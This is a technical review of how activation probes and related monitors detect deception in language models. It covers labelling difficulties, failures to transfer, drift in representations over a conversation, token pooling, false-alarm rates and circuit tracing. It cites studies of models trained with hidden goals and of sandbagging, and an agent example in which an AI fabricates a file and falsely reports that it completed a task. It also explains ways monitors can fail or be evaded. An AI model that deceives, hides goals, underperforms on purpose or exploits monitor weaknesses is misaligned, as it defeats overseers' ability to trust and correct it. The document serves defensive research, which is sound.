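Hopkins and colleagues' detectors scored an AUROC of about 0.7 on new kinds of lie. The same detectors reached 0.95 on familiar kinds with labels of the same sort, so they had evidently learned features specific to those kinds. But a score of 0.7 alone could result from either a bad detector or a bad test. Wrong labels can also raise a detector's score. A detector that recognizes only fiction would score 1 on a test in which every reply labeled a lie is part of a story and every reply labeled honest is not.

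### Ways around the labelling problem

Researchers could avoid having to judge a model's intentions by looking for statements it believes to be false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) do this in *Telling FIBS*, with a dataset of 163,016 conversations. In most of these, an earlier part of the conversation establishes the truth, so they can label a contradiction without investigating the model. They estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, whereas Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of theirs after a review.

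Smith and colleagues think this approach is promising but expect the same difficulties to return. A model can produce a false statement as a reflex, and it isn't clear whether a line of fiction counts as a false statement. Researchers also can't tell whether a statement contradicts the model's belief unless they know that the prompt didn't change that belief. A falsehood detector can also miss a model that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements. In *AgentDecept*, the probe for false claims caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a 2% false positive rate, but a combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive answers caught 35.9%.

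A model's written reasoning can provide better labels, because if a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, there is little doubt that it does. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intention, which is when a probe would be most valuable. It also can't show whether a probe has learned to recognize deception or only text about deceiving.

Developers can also train a model to have a secret and deny it. Researchers then know what they tried to teach the model, but they still have to check whether the model believes it. They can't check by asking if the model has learned to hide the belief. Checking is easier when the secret affects the model's other behavior. For example, a model might adapt its answers to the user's gender while denying that it knows what that gender is.

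Even then, the belief may depend on the context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so. With free users, it behaved like the original model. Their probe detected the denials to business customers with an AUROC of 0.997. When free users asked about the same goal, the AUROC was 0.75, and the probe caught only 2% of the denials at a 2% false positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, with free users, the model might not believe it has the goal. In that case, those denials were honest and the probe was correct not to flag them. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would also learn nothing about how it treated businesses.

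Agents doing real work provide another kind of evidence, because their actions can contradict their claims. An agent that edits a test and then reports that it fixed the program provides stronger evidence of deception than a chatbot that contradicts itself. But natural cases have many possible causes, including confusion and habits from training, and Smith and colleagues think current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all. They still recommend studying these cases, because a detector that finds harmful habits is useful and because good results on natural cases are harder to fake.

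### Training on simple lies

Probe builders reply that machine learning often generalizes from simple examples, so a probe trained on obvious lies might detect subtle ones even if nobody can label the subtle ones perfectly. Smith and colleagues don't claim that this will fail, but they object that nobody could tell whether it had worked on strategic deception, which developers would need to know before pausing a model because of a probe's warning.

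The best support for the builders' reply comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues. Their training examples cover 28 families of falsehoods, many of which end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false answer. When testing a model, they compare the probe's scores with "Yes" and with "No" inserted after a similar question. On tests where agents pursued a hidden task, performance kept improving as training data was added and had not levelled off at the full set of about 153,000 examples. Mixed training data may therefore have failed in earlier work partly because there was too little of it, although the models and probes also differed.

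They also tested lies that nobody could identify from the conversation. In one test, they used questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that changed its answer. One of their probes detected the changed answers almost perfectly on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. In another test, Chinese models made false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and the AUROC was at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

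The most informative test of why transfer fails used eight models with hidden goals. Cooney and colleagues had trained seven of them and found that probes were ineffective at detecting their lies. New probes trained on the general collection of falsehoods reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on two that concealed the user's gender. In most cases, then, the signal was present and the earlier probes had missed it. On the last model, which was supposed to do badly at mathematics on purpose, the new probes reached only 0.63. The figure rose to 0.93 after Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the model's bad behavior into the conversation. They take this as evidence that the model had not believed it had the goal until it saw the example.

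The question at the end, "Did you respond truthfully?", may explain part of this success. Two lies could involve quite different computations while the model tells them, but the question makes the model assess both in the same terms. The shared state may then exist only when the model answers the question and works out whether its reply was true. The models' own answers fit this idea. Hollinsworth and colleagues also measured how much more likely each model was to admit the lie than to deny it, and this simple score had a median AUROC of 0.913 on the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The timing of the shared state matters little to an operator who can ask questions, but these results are weaker evidence that the probe would work for an operator who can only watch the original reply.

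They are also results about falsehoods, which in most cases the model produced because of instructions or training. The agents with hidden tasks, for instance, were following instructions to carry them out. Whether strategic deception shares the same state remains untested. A good test would need models that mislead people without being told to, and that stop when they expect the reader to check. Researchers could apply a probe trained on other kinds of deception to these cases. If it failed, they could train a second probe on some of the new cases and check whether any of the directions it used carried information about the other kinds. If some did, the first probe had missed a shared linear state, and if none did, strategic deception would share no such state with the other kinds.

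## Does a probe read what the model acts on?

A probe that worked on every kind of deception could still be reading something that plays no part in producing the lies, because a language model's later layers use only some of the information in its activations. A probe that reads a by-product of lying will work only as long as the two occur together, which nobody can guarantee for a new model or situation. A model may also act on information that is too faint or too oddly arranged for a probe to find.

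### Information the model carries but does not use

Researchers first used probes to find out what a network had learned and later turned them into safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* recounts. An early probe might test whether a network had learned which words are nouns. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang pointed out that a probe could learn this itself instead of finding it in the activations. They proposed control tasks, in which every word gets a random label. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them. A probe is more trustworthy if it does much better on the real labels than on the random ones.

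A control task can show that the information came from the network, but not that the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite two results from 2021 that made this clear. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had found and measured how much worse the model then did at its task. They found that the probe's accuracy on a property poorly predicted how much the model needed it.

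In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a truth probe. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely when it judged factual statements, then broke its activations down into features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features first by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, then by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

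Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only on the probe's list changed the answer for 6%, although it shifted the probe's own score about five times as much. Removing 16 random features changed it for 1%. The large effect of the features on both lists was expected, because Tiwari and colleagues had chosen them partly for their influence on the answer. The 6% is more informative because it shows that the features the probe relied on most had some influence, but much less than their weight in the probe would suggest. Removing the influential features didn't make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

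A probe may also give weight to information that the model doesn't use, because that information helps cancel noise. In the earlier example of an activation (s + n, n), where s is the deception signal and n is noise, the best probe has weights (1, −1), although only the first number carries the signal. If the later layers use only that number, half of the probe's weight is on a number that doesn't affect the answer. Adding a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction changes the first number by only 0.71.

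Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this pattern in three models from different families. They built a series of directions ranging from one that corrects for noise, as (1, −1) does, to the plain difference between the average activations. They tested each direction as a probe and for steering, with the steering strength set to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by a fixed amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), steering favored directions closer to the plain difference than probing did.

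Restricting probes to directions that strongly affect the model may lower their accuracy only slightly. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), probes restricted this way had a median accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for unrestricted probes, and were substantially better for steering.

### Information the model uses but a probe may miss

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two yes-or-no features of its input. The easy feature could be computed as a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one needed a highly nonlinear calculation. The network learned both perfectly, and its last step computed each as a weighted sum of the same hidden units. Yet the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in those units and the hard feature only about 5%. Networks tend to learn easy features first, which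 gives those features a head start. A nonlinear feature can also be computed in several ways, and a network that mixes them spreads the result thinly over many dimensions.

A probe with the right labels could still find the hard feature, because the network's last step is a linear readout of it. But a probe trained on examples that contain both features could easily rely on the easy one. The easy feature has ten times the variance, so it is about three times as large, and the probe needs only about a third of the weight on it to move its score by the same amount. The usual penalty on squared weights is then a tenth as large. If the lies in the training set share a hostile tone, the probe will tend to rely on the tone, even if the activations also encode that the statements are false.

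Methods that start with the directions of greatest variance are more exposed to this problem. Yoo and Skapars, for example, looked for shared signs of deception only among the 100 directions along which their role-play activations varied most. Comparing whole models can also mislead. Lampinen and colleagues describe experiments in which a network that had learned both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy feature, and very different from one that had learned only the hard feature. The same measure might therefore fail to distinguish a model that had learned to deceive from one that hadn't.

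In the extreme case, a system can use information that no linear probe could read. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A simple scheme hides each number by adding a secret number to it. If the secret numbers are 52 and 31, then 7 becomes 59 and 5 becomes 36. Anyone can add 59 and 36 to get 95, but only someone who knows the secret numbers can subtract their sum, 83, to get the answer, 12. More elaborate schemes can handle any calculation built from additions and multiplications.

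A language model is unlikely to learn anything like this, because calculating with encrypted data is very slow. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the extra computation may push networks toward simpler formats. But the example still weakens the argument that difficult reasoning must pass through a readable format. One part of a network can use another part's result even if an outside observer can't read it, so the argument has to rest on efficiency.

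Less exotic networks can also rearrange their activations without changing what they do. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyzed this mathematically for networks with two linear layers, whose output for an input x is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

A linear network with output W₂W₁x has hidden activation W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activation to QW₁x. The output stays the same because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. For example, if a network has one hidden unit and its two layers multiply by 1 and then by 2, changing these weights to −1 and −2 still doubles the input but reverses the sign of the hidden unit. A probe on that unit that had ranked every case correctly would now rank every case backwards, so its AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.

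Braun and colleagues worked out the full set of such arrangements. The set is so large that they could choose one in which the hidden activations for a list of items formed the shape of an elephant, while the network still gave the right answers. When they let the weights drift among equivalent solutions, a linear decoder fitted at the start soon failed, although the network still did its task. An operator could fit a new decoder if the rearrangement lost no information, but would first have to notice that the old one had stopped working.

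Some networks have less freedom than this. Braun and colleagues prove that if a network is as robust as possible to small random errors in its weights, the similarities between its hidden activations must reflect the task. Robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data don't require this. Even the more constrained networks can rotate all their activations together, which is enough to make a fixed probe fail. A deployed model's weights stay fixed during use, but further training could change them.

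The same activations can also lead to different behavior. In the network with one hidden unit, changing only the second weight from 2 to −2 reverses every output but doesn't change the hidden unit's activations. If the output were a report, a probe on that unit would give the same scores to a network whose reports were all true and one whose reports were all false.

### True and false can change places during a conversation

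A direction can change its meaning even while the weights stay fixed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They added each possible answer in turn and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a logistic regression that scored true answers above false ones. If φ(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the true and false answers, the margin is

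margin = sum over questions of [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

A question whose true answer scores 2 and whose false answer scores −1 adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, it subtracts 3. A negative margin means the direction still separates the answers, but the false ones are now on the side where the true ones used to be.

Lampinen and colleagues first tried the children's game of opposite day, in which a user tells the model to give the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with reversed answers follow. After these exchanges, the margin on other factual questions turned negative, and the model's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The direction may have represented the expected answer instead of the true one, as in Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training set, so that the regression had to find a direction that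 tracked the truth both during the game and outside it.

The improved direction still failed in longer conversations. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In another, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers placed these conversations, which Gemma had not written, before the questions. The margin stayed positive for general facts but became negative for questions related to the conversation. Gemma's answers changed similarly. After the chakras conversation, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while accuracy on general facts was still 95.0%.

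A fixed probe fails here even though the model's activations contain plenty of information for it to read. Its weights and threshold reflect which side true answers were on when someone fitted it. If true and false answers have since switched sides, a lie detector based on that direction will pass false claims and flag true ones. An operator who tested the probe halfway through the conversation with a question about sound in space would miss this failure, because the probe would work on that question.

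The reversals seem to depend on the role the model is playing. In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun caused very little change. The direction may track what the current character would treat as true. If so, a false claim about chakras might be sincere within the role, much as the model trained to promote Bird Labs may not have believed it had that goal when talking to free users. An operator worried about false statements would still want to catch that claim. The researchers tested only a few conversations and found little reliable change in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma.

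A probe fitted anew for each situation can do worse than a fixed one. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes fitted separately for each wording, on conversations with allies, had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on conversations with rivals. A single probe fitted on one other wording stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, so much of the apparent change between wordings came from refitting the probe. But when Jayabahu applied fixed probes to a version of the game in which the model had to work out the secret bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. An operator would need labelled lies from each new situation to know whether a fixed or a new probe would work better there.

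### A second model can find the signal

Gemma's activations changed in response to conversations it had only read, so a state that accompanies deception can also arise in a model that isn't deceiving anyone. In a more practical example, Zhang and colleagues' AgentDecept puts agents under pressure in 477 tasks, using such things as a notice claiming authority, a broken file or a limit on queries. In one task, an agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label was unreadable. One agent said so. Another created its own text file with the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task.

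A separate model voted three times on whether each report was materially misleading. It labeled 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive and none of Claude Opus 5's. The labels describe the reports and don't require intent to deceive, so an agent that misread its own log could in principle get the same label as one that set out to mislead the user.

The probe used to detect Gemini's false claims read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which had only the transcripts. It reached an AUROC of 0.979 on those claims but caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%. The probe may have detected contradictions with the log, or Gemini's way of phrasing unsupported claims. Either would produce a high AUROC whether Gemini had stored a plan to deceive, worked it out while writing the report, or had no such plan.

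Such signals also seem to transfer fairly well between models. Sadeghi and Becker used a linear map fitted on neutral text to convert probes from one model's activations to another's. The converted probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. Steering directions transferred less well than probes in 11 of 12 model pairs, although most of those comparisons were too uncertain to classify. The signals that probes read may therefore be more similar across models than the ways models act on them.

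Reading a second model's internals works even when the deceiving model's internals are secret or hold nothing in a readable form. But it can only catch deceptions that leave evidence in the transcript, and a monitor that reads the text might catch those too.

### What activations add to the text

In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025), Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim proposed judging probes by how much they improve a monitor that already reads the text. They compared a monitor that could see the probe's score for each token with one that could not. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 adds little if a monitor already reaches 0.94 from the text alone. They found "weak but encouraging" gains from existing probes.

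Newer probes have done better against text monitors, at least in some settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents a normal task and, in some runs, a hidden second task that the user had not requested. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and read the activations. Their best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors. The difference was larger at a 1% false positive rate. Of the steps after the agent had begun its hidden task, one probe on the largest Qwen model they tested flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more than a text monitor did.

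Part of this gain may come from access to more text. The monitors could not read the agent's reasoning or its system prompt. The agent's activations depend on everything in its context, including the instruction to pursue a hidden task. If a model had formed its own plan, its context would contain no such instruction for the activations to reflect.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two models with different hidden goals. They asked both models about a goal that only one of them had, and both denied having it. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure and contained nothing a text monitor could use to identify the lies. The probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of lies at a 3% false positive rate. Replaying the denials through a third model would not have worked, because the goal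 was only in the liar's weights. This is the clearest evidence that activations can reveal something the transcript doesn't. But the researchers had trained the goal into the model and asked about it directly, and the test doesn't show whether the model represented the goal before they asked.

### What steering proves about use

In defense of probes, some probe directions do affect behavior. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fitted a direction that distinguished a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, then steered the model along it on 617 other questions. Switching from strong steering one way to strong steering the other way changed the results by 9.1 percentage points, while control directions had no significant effect. So the later layers responded to this particular direction, not just to any disturbance of the same size. The experiment that steered agents about to report falsely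 is weaker evidence because it lacked such a control.

Even if steering along a direction changes a model's behavior, the model may not have been using that direction beforehand. Suppose that a model lies when two internal signals add up to more than 1, and that in one case the first signal is 0 and the second is 2. Subtracting 10 from the first signal makes the model honest, although that signal contributed nothing to the lie. Setting the first signal to 0 changes nothing, because it was already 0. Removing a signal's existing value is therefore a better test of whether it caused a lie than adding or subtracting a large amount.

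Removal can also mislead in the other direction. If both signals are 2, removing either one leaves the lie in place, although each is enough to cause it. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable some of a language model's attention heads, later components partly compensate. They compare this with experiments on zebra finches, in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region.

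Steering along the same direction can also have different effects in different contexts. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer that made Gemma more likely to say "Yes". After the chakras conversation, steering along that direction made it more likely to say "No" to questions about chakras. After the conversation about consciousness, the effect stayed roughly the same. So a steering experiment on short prompts can't show what a direction does late in a long conversation.

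A probe can read a bit more accurately than another and still have less effect on the model's answers when its direction is used for steering. In one of Jayabahu's experiments on Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted on both allies and rivals read the true bit more accurately than one fitted only on allies. But when the bit was 1, steering along the more accurate probe's direction moved the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 37% and 52%, while steering along the other probe's direction moved it between 16% and 93%. Even this larger effect may not involve the truth, because Jayabahu added the same push in every conversation, which might have made the model more inclined to answer "1".

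*Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading and steering together make a stronger test than either alone. Hu and colleagues add that even a successful intervention doesn't establish what the signal does. If removing a direction turned false reports into honest ones, the direction might have represented the falsehood, a wish to please the user or an expectation that nobody would check. These explanations make different predictions. If the job succeeds and the report stays the same, a signal for falsehood should change but a signal for pleasing the user should not. A signal for whether anyone will check should change when the user promises to look in the mailbox, even if the agent has done nothing differently.

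## What monitoring transient computation would require

Operators usually won't know whether an agent's deception, if any, would involve a stored plan, a briefly held plan, a plan spread over many places, or no plan at all. A monitor that works for one of these cases can fail completely on another.

A stored plan is the easiest case to monitor. Attention carries it to later tokens, so a linear probe that misses it at one token may detect it at the next. The signal may be faint at each token, so it makes sense to average the scores across tokens. Li and colleagues found a signal in agents that went on to make false reports, and it followed this pattern over the first ten steps, whether or not it came from a stored plan. But after eleven steps, most of their detectors fell back to near chance, perhaps because few runs lasted that long.

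### One decisive token among two hundred

To catch a brief state, a monitor needs a different way of pooling token scores (combining them into a verdict). Suppose a reply has 200 tokens, and each token's score is independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a deceptive reply, one decisive token has a mean score of 6 instead.

Averaging over 200 tokens reduces the noise to 1/√200, or about 0.07, so a threshold of 0.16 flags 1% of honest replies. But the decisive token raises the average by only 6/200 = 0.03, so averaging catches only about 3% of deceptive replies. If the monitor uses the highest token score instead, the threshold must be 3.9 to flag 1% of honest replies. The decisive token usually scores well above 3.9, so the monitor catches about 98% of deceptive replies.

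The results reverse if the deception raises every token's score by 0.3. An operator who doesn't know which pattern to expect can use both rules, each with a 0.5% false positive rate, and lose very little.

| Pooling rule | One token averages 6 | Every token scores 0.3 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3% | 97% |
| Maximum | 98% | 3% |
| Both, at 0.5% each | 97% | 95% |

In real replies, token scores tend to rise and fall together because the tokens share a topic, a tone and a context. Suppose all the token scores in a reply shift by the same offset, which varies between replies with standard deviation 1. The threshold for the maximum then rises to 5.3, and detection of the brief state falls from 98% to about 69%. Averaging can't remove an offset that all the tokens share, so its detection of the sustained signal falls from 97% to about 2%.

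The threshold error that Cooney and colleagues found suggests that real token scores within a reply are correlated. If they were independent, the averages for whole replies would vary much less than the scores for single tokens. Setting the threshold by replies would then have lowered it and raised the detection rate, but the detection rate fell.

Pooling can also change the conclusion of an experiment. In 2026 a researcher trained probes on role-play and tested them on 912 sandbagging replies, using activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researcher also tested the probes with each reply replaced by a fixed sentence giving the same answer. The replacement raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 when activations were averaged over the whole reply, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 when they were averaged over only the last four tokens. The test used only one fixed sentence, and in an earlier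 trial on a Gemma model the sentence made almost no difference with whole-reply averaging.

Other results suggest that pooling often matters less. The choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variation in performance among Natarajan and colleagues' probes. None of their options, which included the first five tokens and all but the last ten, isolates a single decisive word. Bajwa and Poesio note that averaging was among the best pooling rules for probes that detect high-stakes conversations, where the evidence may be spread throughout the text.

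### Finding a short passage in a very long text

Brief states are harder to detect in long conversations. With 200,000 tokens and independent noise, taking the maximum score would catch about 75% of the deceptive replies in the first example, and averaging the scores would catch barely more than the 1% it flags by chance.

Google faced a similar problem with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, with a harmful request before, after or in the middle of a lot of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99.13% of the harmful prompts.

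An attention probe did only slightly better, missing 87.88%. This kind of probe learns one set of weights, q, to decide which tokens matter, and another, v, to score them:

score = Σ exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j)

Here y_j is the activation at token j after a small neural network has processed it. If one harmful token has q·y = 8 and every other token has q·y = 0, the harmful token gets e⁸ (about 2,981) times as much weight as any other. In a prompt of 200 tokens, it has 94% of the total weight, but in a prompt of a million tokens it has only 0.3%.

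Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3.03% of the long harmful prompts and flagged 1.23% of the long harmless ones. Another design, which took the highest score separately for each of 20 sets of weights, missed none of the harmful prompts but flagged 82.14% of the harmless ones. An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked well, but training on them cost 22 times as much.

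These probes had an easier target than a brief internal state because the harmful request was in the text. The selected design still missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

For Anthropic's filters against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, instead trained a probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one stray high score would not flag a whole conversation. They expected harmful text to produce consistent evidence, but a brief state might not. In the first example, a 16-token window would reduce the decisive token's score from 6 to 0.375, only 1.5 times the noise that remains after averaging.

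### Computation is cheap and false alarms are expensive

A brief state may also appear in only a few layers, but a monitor can read every layer with little extra computation. A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. In a model with 80 layers of width 8,192, a probe at every layer needs 2 × 80 × 8,192, or about 1.3 million, operations per token. Running a model with 70 billion parameters takes roughly 140 billion operations per token by the same kind of estimate, more than 100,000 times as many.

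Measured overhead is also low. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) timed detectors that read activations to find made-up facts. They added a median of 0.5% to generation time when they took the maximum and 0.4% when they took the average.

Storing the activations takes more resources. At two bytes per number, the same 80 layers produce about 1.3 megabytes per token, or 131 gigabytes for a 100,000-token conversation. An operator might have to store this data for a model that reasons in hidden steps.

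Reading more layers also makes false alarms from noise more likely. If the monitor takes the highest score over 80 layers and 200 tokens, and all 16,000 scores are independent, detection in the first example falls from 98% to about 88%. A single probe trained on all the layers together avoids this problem. Cunningham and colleagues got their best results with such a probe, which let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, and got worse results whenever they used fewer layers.

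False alarms become the main problem when deception is rare. Suppose that one case in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a monitor catches 95% of deceptive cases and flags 1% of honest ones. In a million cases, it catches 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and flags 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are true. For half the alarms to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, and a threshold that strict can make the monitor miss most deceptive cases. The probe that Zhang and colleagues used on Gemini's reports already missed most deceptive runs at a 1% false positive rate per turn. Using several probes for different kinds of deception adds more false alarms. Ten independent probes with a 1% false positive rate each would together flag almost 10% of honest cases.

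A second check on the flagged cases can help. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 deceptive and 100 honest cases from the original million, so nearly half the remaining alarms are true. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Anthropic's probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries. Kramár and colleagues relied on a probe when its score was very low or very high and used a language model for scores in between. The language model handled about 8% of cases, and the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone.

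This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. Anthropic's probe and its text classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did, which is encouraging. But a text classifier makes a poor second check for deception that is visible only in the activations, because it would label the transcript harmless and the alarm would be dismissed. An operator would need a second check that provides new evidence, such as questioning the model or examining its internals more closely.

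### Reading information that no weighted sum reveals

A probe may have to combine information nonlinearly, as in the earlier exclusive-or example, where it must detect whether exactly one of two features at different tokens is 1.

An attention probe can detect whether two binary features at different tokens differ by using two heads, each with its own weights. The first head gives most of its weight to a token whose feature is 1, so its output is close to 1 if either feature is 1. The second gives most of its weight to a token whose feature is 0, so its output is close to 1 only if both features are 1. Subtracting the second output from the first gives about 1 when the features differ and about 0 when they match. If both features are at the same token, a small neural network or a probe that multiplies pairs of numbers can detect whether they differ.

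Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four monitor designs, all trained on their large collection of falsehoods. A linear probe and a small neural network each used only one token. The other two designs used several tokens and six layers together. One was a small transformer, and the other measured which activation values rise and fall together from token to token, which amounts to looking at products of pairs of values.

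The more complex designs had a large advantage on new examples from the training collection. On the largest Qwen model, both multi-token probes had AUROCs above 0.99, compared with an average of 0.925 for linear probes at single layers. Much of this advantage disappeared when Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on agents with hidden tasks. On most of the larger models, all four designs were within 0.05 of each other.

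The exception was Kimi K3, where the multi-token designs reached 0.98, the small neural network 0.94 and the linear probe 0.89. The neural network used the same token as the linear probe, so the nonlinear calculation seems to have helped. The improvement from 0.94 to 0.98 could have come from using more tokens, combining the layers or both.

A more flexible probe can also fit more accidental features of its training examples. Moustafa and colleagues found that a probe using products of pairs of its inputs averaged an AUROC of 0.42 on a Mistral model, compared with 0.47 for a linear probe. Their training set may have been too small for the extra flexibility to help.

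### Tracing how the model produced a word

Instead of reading activations at chosen places, an investigator can trace how they affect each other and, eventually, the output. The components and connections that produce a particular result are called a circuit. If the model has spread its reasoning over many layers and tokens, this could show how the pieces combine. One measure of how much feature i contributes to feature j is

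contribution = (∂f_j/∂f_i) · f_i

where f_i and f_j are the features' strengths. If f_i is 4, and f_j rises half as much as f_i when f_i rises slightly, the contribution is 2. Repeating this throughout the model gives an attribution graph, which traces an output word back to the prompt. For the word "deleted" in a false report, the graph might show whether the model relied on the error message or only on what such reports usually contain.

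Building a graph for every token takes too much compute. According to *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026), the compute required grows in proportion to the number of layers, the number of features in the dictionary and the length of the text. Each graph explains one output, so a 400-token report could need 400 graphs.

The graphs are also incomplete. *ADAG* (2026) presents software that traces circuits and describes their parts in words. To keep the calculation manageable, it treats nonlinear steps as multiplication by a constant taken from the one input being traced. It follows the information that attention moves, but not how the attention weights were computed. It also drops neurons that contribute less than a set fraction of the output. If that fraction were 0.5% and 1,000 neurons contributed 0.1% each, the graph would omit all of them.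 It could therefore miss the kind of widely distributed computation that linear probes also miss.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) turns circuit tracing into a monitor. It trains a classifier on properties of the graphs that circuit tracing produces, to predict whether steps in a model's reasoning are correct. But a model can reason correctly toward a false report, so a deception monitor would need to be trained on graphs of deception. For now, circuit tracing is better suited to investigating the few cases that a low-compute probe has flagged. Investigators could use the Jacobian lens to decide where to start, though it recognizes only single-token concepts.

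### Asking the model for a verdict

If deception is tacit, no internal state represents it, but asking the model a question may create one. After an agent reports that it has deleted the threads, the software can add "Did you respond truthfully?" and an answer. While processing them, the model may compare its report with the log, and a probe can read the result at the answer. Running this check on a copy of the conversation keeps the question from affecting the agent's work. Adding 15 tokens to check a 400-token report increases the computation by about 4%.

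Hollinsworth and colleagues subtract the probe's score for "No" from its score for "Yes", which cancels out effects unrelated to the answer. Suppose an unusual topic adds 3 to every score and a false answer adds another 1. "Yes" then scores 4 and "No" scores 3 after a lie, and the scores are reversed after an honest reply. Subtracting removes the topic's 3 points, leaving a difference of 1 after a lie and −1 after an honest reply.

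von Klinski and colleagues report a hypothesis about why this might work, which is that a lie becomes more prominent in the activations when the model has to evaluate what it has just said. The evidence is mixed. Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on answers to "Did you lie?", including answers from models that confessed and models that kept up the lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies the probe caught and the share of honest replies it passed. The median was 0.81 for lies that the researchers had prompted and 0.65 for lies they had trained into models. The probe modelled on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work managed only 0.52 on the trained lies.

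Training seems to have caused at least part of this decline. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 when Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, but it did worse on models trained to hide the same information.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that the effect of adding a follow-up exchange ranged from no difference to a large improvement in detection on Llama models, depending on the dataset, but that it made detection slightly to moderately worse on Qwen models. Moustafa and colleagues found that a follow-up probe trained on other kinds of lie had an average AUROC of 0.41 on their four tests. Probes trained on part of each test reached 0.93 on the rest, using activations from the same token, so those activations contained a signal that the transferred probe had not learned to detect.

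The choice of question matters too. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that it changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on models with 9 billion parameters or more. In long coding jobs, general questions produced false alarms even on large models, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. An operator who doesn't know what to suspect may be unable to ask such a specific question.

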